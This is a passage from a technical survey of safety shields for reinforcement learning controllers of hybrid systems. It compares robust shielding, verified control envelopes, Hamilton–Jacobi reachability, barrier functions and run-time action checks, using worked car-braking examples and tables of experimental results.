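Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows the exact probability of every move. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a set of possible values. The shield has to limit the risk even if an opponent picks the least favourable values from these sets in every state.

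Their shield gives the learner a budget, which is the probability of failure it may still incur. With each action, the learner also chooses a budget for each possible next state, and the expected value of these budgets must not exceed the current budget. In the two-room example, the robot starts with a budget of 1/2. It can assign a budget of 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, since the average is 1/2. The risky action is then available only in room 1.

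Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove four theorems about this shield:

- Theorem 1 says that a controller that follows the shield always has an allowed choice and stays within the permitted risk, whichever probabilities the opponent picks.
- Theorem 2 says that for every safe controller, some controller that follows the shield achieves nearly the same reward.
- Theorem 3 says that the shield is also safe for the real system if the real probabilities lie in the sets.
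- Theorem 4 limits how much reward the learner loses because of inaccurate estimates.

Theorem 2 does not contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because the shield has more information. The learner must divide the budget before the coin toss, so the shield has a record of how much risk the controller could take in the other room. In Heck and colleagues' setting, the shield receives only the states and choices along the current run.

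Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain the sets by simulating every action in every state many times and computing a confidence interval for each probability. The guarantee then holds for the real system with the combined confidence of all the intervals, which was 95 per cent in their experiments. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. A shield based on the estimated probabilities alone often exceeded the permitted risk when samples were scarce. The shields with intervals stayed within the limit in the tests, but each test measured safety on only 15 runs for each of three random seeds.

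If the designer does not know which moves can occur, the method needs a lower limit on the probability of every possible move, because samples alone cannot rule out a move. With this limit, other moves can be ruled out once the observed moves account for so much of the probability that less than the limit remains. A grid over a hybrid system may have no such limit. The ball can enter some cells only from a tiny corner of another cell, so the probability of such a move can be arbitrarily close to zero.

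Theorem 1 allows the real system to have infinitely many states, so in principle it could apply to such a grid if the sets covered the probabilities for every state in a cell. Theorem 2 is harder to apply because it requires each sequence of cells and actions to correspond to only one real run. With continuous random outcomes, infinitely many runs can pass through the same cells.

Risks add up over repeated decisions, so if every decision carries some minimum risk, a limit on the total risk can hold only for a limited time. In a two-minute ball game, a total risk of 1 per cent allows an average risk of only about 8 in a million per decision.

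## Safe action sets computed without a grid

The shields for hybrid systems described so far are tables that list the safe actions in each cell of a grid. For some systems, a short formula can replace the table. For example, a car that must not hit a wall may accelerate whenever the wall is far enough away, and a designer can work out that distance by hand. Other methods describe the safe states through the values of a function, or check each action just before the controller takes it.

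### A braking condition

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a wall at distance D. It can accelerate at rate A, keep its speed, or brake at rate b, and its decisions are at most T seconds apart. If it brakes, it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed until then is v/2, so its stopping distance is v²/(2b).

The car can stay safe as long as D > v²/2b, and an action is safe if this will still be true at the next decision. At full acceleration the car covers vT + AT²/2 in one period and reaches the speed v + AT. It may therefore accelerate if

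D > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b.

The table gives the distances for v = 20 metres per second, A = 2, b = 5 and T = 0.5.

| Action | Distance in one period | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance | Wall must be farther than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |
| keep speed | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| brake | 9.375 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.625 m | 40 m |

If the wall is 52 metres away, the car may keep its speed or brake. At 45 metres it has to brake.

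A designer proves these rules safe by showing three things about the invariant D > v²/2b: it implies that the car has not hit the wall, every allowed action preserves it, and braking is always allowed while it holds. A shorter period would not increase the distances in the last column, so the invariant also holds at every moment between decisions, whereas the soundness theorem for cells covered only the decisions.

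The proof works for all positive values of A, b and T. A grid that did the same would need three more dimensions.

### Envelopes checked by a theorem prover

Researchers in this area call such a set of actions with safety conditions a control envelope. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, introduced the use of verified envelopes to constrain a learner. A person writes the controller and the differential equations as a program and states the claim in differential dynamic logic:

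start → [(control; motion)*] safe.

This means that every run from a permitted starting state stays safe, no matter how many times the program repeats the cycle of decision and motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then checks a proof, which needs an invariant such as D > v²/2b. A proof may be hard to find, and the completeness theorem of Abou El Wafa and Platzer does not guarantee that one exists, because it does not cover claims about all runs of a loop.

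The tool ModelPlex turns the verified model into two tests that run alongside the learner. The first checks whether the model allows the proposed action, and the second checks whether the system's last movement fits the model's differential equations. Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner stays safe during training if the environment behaves as modelled. If the second test fails, their algorithm lets the learner take any action, since the proof no longer applies.

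They tried this on a car following another, using Q-learning, a simple method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. The table shows how the learned controllers performed after 100,000 training steps, counted by starting state.

| Controller | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained within the envelope | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Trained without it | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

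The envelope kept the controller from ever crashing, but the controller still lost the car ahead from 96 per cent of the starting states. The model also makes the task easier by letting the follower choose the relative acceleration of the two cars, which leaves out sudden braking by the car ahead.

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that finds the conditions automatically from the actions, differential equations and safety requirement that the designer supplies. An optimal solution always exists as a formula in a logic for two-player games, and it describes the winning set W and the most permissive strategy. But a controller would have to solve the game to evaluate this formula, so the formula only restates the problem.

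CESAR therefore looks for a formula that needs only arithmetic. It first assumes that the controller picks one action and repeats it forever. The paper's example is a train that must stop before a given point. The repeated action is braking, and solving the equations gives the same two conditions as for the car. If one action is not enough, the tool allows one switch between actions, then two, and so on.

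In another example, a robot in an L-shaped corridor can move only left or down at speed V. From the horizontal arm, it has to go left and then turn down into the vertical arm, which is 2R wide. CESAR finds that this is safe only if VT < 2R, since the robot could otherwise cross the whole arm in the time T between two decisions. No finite number of switches is enough for a vehicle that has to keep manoeuvring forever, such as one on a circular track.

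The tool can also compute the states from which the environment wins. If these and the controller's winning states together cover every state, the answer is optimal. This check can distinguish an uncontrollable system from one on which the method failed, whereas an empty result from a grid method cannot.

CESAR's scalability is limited by its use of quantifier elimination, which takes doubly exponential time. One of its test problems took 26 seconds with an extra simplification step but more than 20 minutes without it.

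*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a much wider class of games. Its tool generates a candidate invariant for each loop and then checks it, so a bad candidate slows the tool down but doesn't make the result unsafe. The tool took 233 seconds to solve a track problem that requires infinitely many changes of direction, and 91 seconds to solve a highway problem with an adversarial car ahead.

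The new tool did less well on 25 problems in which a quadcopter had to reach a target between randomly placed obstacles. It solved 17 and exceeded the 20-minute limit on the other 8. NYCS, a tool that represents sets of states as polytopes, solved all 25. However, NYCS needs a numerical value for every parameter, whereas the new tool can return one formula for all values of quantities such as braking power.

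A fixed formula must be safe for the weakest brakes a vehicle might have. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that becomes less cautious as it gathers measurements. In one example, a train given the command u accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The designer proves safety once for all valid bounds on θ and φ, and the shield inserts tighter bounds as it obtains them.

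The measurements are noisy, so this part of the guarantee is statistical. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. For a bound that may be wrong with probability 10⁻⁸, a single measurement needs a margin of about 2.8 metres per second squared, while the average of 100 measurements needs only 0.28. The shield adds up these error probabilities and skips any update that would push the total above a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁶. The program that selects the measurements must not have access to their values, or it could keep only the favourable ones.

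All the required proofs are decidable if the unknowns are plain numbers and the differential equations have polynomial solutions. In other cases, such as a track whose slope varies, a person may have to guide the prover.

An error in one of the paper's formulas shows why a machine should check such conditions. As printed, the train's safety condition uses the upper bound on θ for every command, which is correct for acceleration but not for braking. If φ is zero and θ is between 0.8 and 1.2, the command u = −2 may slow the train at only 1.6 metres per second squared, but the formula uses 2.4. For negative commands it should use the lower bound. With the printed formula, the required proof that every allowed action preserves the invariant would fail.

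### Value functions from a differential game

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the winning set W from a value function, so nobody has to guess an invariant. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, with negative values for failure states. The value V(x) is the smallest g that occurs on a run from x when the controller acts to maximize that minimum and the disturbances act to minimize it. W consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

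For the car, g = D and

V = D − v²/2b,

which is the distance left over if it brakes now. When the car accelerates at rate a, V changes at the rate −v − va/b. This is zero for a = −b and negative for any weaker braking, so only full braking preserves the margin.

For other systems, a program computes V by solving

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), g(x) − V } = 0,

where f gives the system's motion under action u and disturbance d, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes along that motion. The program starts with V = g at the end of a time horizon and works backwards. If V eventually stops changing, it describes safety for all time.

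In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) extended their earlier work on such functions for hybrid automata. They use one value function per location. At each step backwards in time, the program compares staying in the location with every available switch, including any reset, and keeps the best value. Where the automaton must switch, the program compares only the switches.

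In the new paper, Borquez and colleagues turn this function into a safety filter. The filter rejects any switch to a state with V < 0. Otherwise, it doesn't change the controller's actions until V reaches zero, when it applies the safest action. They prove that the filtered system never leaves the safe set.

The theorem assumes that the filter can act the moment V reaches zero. With the wall at 45 metres, the car in the table has V = 5, so the filter would let it accelerate. If the next decision came half a second later, the car could no longer stop in time. A filter that acts at fixed intervals therefore has to check what V will be at the next decision, or keep a margin.

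The theorem also assumes the exact function V, whereas the program computes an approximation at the points of a grid. The computation therefore still relies on cells, even though the method's definition does not, and numerical errors may cause the program to classify unsafe actions as safe.

Borquez and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a jumping robot and on a spacecraft that must wait 300 seconds after each 60-second burn. The filter prevented the collisions in their examples and took less than 0.2 milliseconds per decision.

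A second method in the paper computes the states from which the system can reach a goal without failing on the way. The paper uses it to guide a four-legged robot through an obstacle course. The model had four continuous variables on a grid of 70 × 70 × 40 × 5 points, and the computation took about seven hours. A fifth variable with 40 points would extend this to about 12 days.

They compared the planner in simulation with model predictive control, which plans a few seconds ahead at every step. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision among those that reached the goal, with 100 runs in each case.

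| Disturbance | Value function | Predictive control | Predictive control with a barrier constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.2 m/s | 99 | 84 | 90 |
| 0.4 m/s | 81 | 48 | 44 |

The value function allowed for disturbances of up to 0.5 metres per second, yet 19 per cent of the runs in the last row ended in a collision. Borquez and colleagues explain that the simulated robot did not follow the planner's commands perfectly, which could push the total disturbance above the limit. The collisions averaged about 5 centimetres deep, within the error of a grid with 10-centimetre spacing.

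The real robot had no collisions in ten reported trials, which used both a conventional and a learned walking controller. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 41 per cent, by the same calculation used for the ball. The experiment also differs from shielding because the planner gave the learned controller speeds and gaits to follow, rather than restricting its joint movements. The guarantee depended on how well the controller followed these commands.

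### Barrier functions

A designer who does not need the largest safe set can look for any function h that satisfies a suitable inequality. In discrete time, h is a barrier function if h(x) ≥ 0 implies that x is safe, and if every such state has an action for which all possible next states x⁺ satisfy

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

for a fixed γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1. The shield allows every action that satisfies the inequality. Since h then never becomes negative, the system stays safe at every decision.

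For the car, h = D − v²/2b works. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the wall, h is 20. Accelerating would reduce h to 5.65, which is acceptable for γ = 1, where the conditions are the same as the envelope's. With γ = 0.3, h may not fall below 14, so the car must already brake at 1.93 metres per second squared or more. A smaller γ makes the car brake earlier and more gently.

The distance D alone is not a barrier function, because D can be positive when no action can prevent a crash, such as at one metre from the wall and 20 metres per second. The barrier constraint in the robot comparison used only the distance to the obstacles, and the program could relax the constraint when no action satisfied it. The poor results in the last column are therefore weak evidence against barrier functions that satisfy the definition.

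Finding a valid h is often hard, so researchers may train a neural network to represent it. Training checks the inequality only at sample points, and a single state with h ≥ 0 and no suitable action invalidates the proof, so a separate program must verify that the inequality holds throughout the set. This check has the same form as using δ-decisions to test a proposed set W.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) adds that barrier functions often exclude many safe states, and that noise, measurement errors and limits on the actions are difficult to include. Most methods also require the motion to depend linearly on the action, which usually makes finding the closest safe action a simple optimization problem.

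### Checking the action at run time

A shield can also wait until the controller proposes an action and analyse only the current state. Kochdumper and colleagues compute one set that contains every state the system could reach within a short horizon under any available action. This set is a polynomial zonotope, which is described by polynomials in a few parameters. Some of these parameters represent the action, so the program can identify which actions might lead to an unsafe region. The others represent noise and approximation errors, and an action must be safe for all their values.

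If the proposed action may be unsafe, the shield replaces it with the closest one it can show to be safe. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, and the safe steering commands are those at most −0.3 or at least 0.5. The shield changes a proposed command of 0.2 to 0.5. Because the safe commands form two separate ranges, the shield has to solve a mixed-integer problem, which involves choosing a range and finding the closest command within it.

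The basic theorem covers only the chosen horizon. An action can be harmless for two seconds and still make a later crash inevitable. To rule this out, the shield can check that a fallback, such as braking to a standstill, will still be available after the next period. If the check fails, the car uses the fallback confirmed one period earlier. For the car at 52 metres, this check rejects an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and the closest acceptable value is about 0.93.

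This kind of fallback needs somewhere the system can stay safely. A stationary car is safe, but the bouncing ball fails if it comes to rest, so a run-time shield would have to confirm a plan for hitting it forever. That again requires an invariant or a precomputed winning set.

Checking actions at run time moves the computation from the designer's computer to the controller. A table lookup needs only a few comparisons, and an envelope needs one formula. JuliaReach needed about 20 milliseconds on average to enclose the successors of one cell of the ball's grid. At that speed, the shield could check one action within the ball's control period of 100 milliseconds, but checking a long fallback could take too long. A run-time check can account for obstacles unknown at design time, and the computation it needs does not grow with the number of cells.

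### Comparison with the grid

| Method | Guarantee | Dimension | Dynamics | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with enclosures | proved for the model | few variables | any that the enclosure tool supports | model and grid |
| Grid with simulation | statistical | few variables | any that a simulator can run | model, grid and tests |
| Verified envelope | proved, often for all parameter values | limited by the arithmetic | easiest with polynomial solutions | model, often also invariant and proof |
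| Hamilton–Jacobi | proved for the exact value function, approximate in practice | about four or five variables | nonlinear, with jumps | model and failure set |
| Barrier function | proved if the inequality is verified | limited by verification | usually linear in the action | finding the function |
| Run-time check | proved for the horizon, or longer with a fallback | many variables | nonlinear with bounded noise | model and fallback |

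None of these methods contradicts the undecidability theorem, because each may fail to find a safe strategy that exists. A prover accepts only correct proofs, but the search for an invariant may never succeed. CESAR can miss strategies that need more switches than it tries. Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that their computation may not terminate for some hybrid systems. A run-time check may reject a safe action because the designer chose the wrong fallback. Better software cannot remove all such failures, since no procedure can confirm safety in every safe case.
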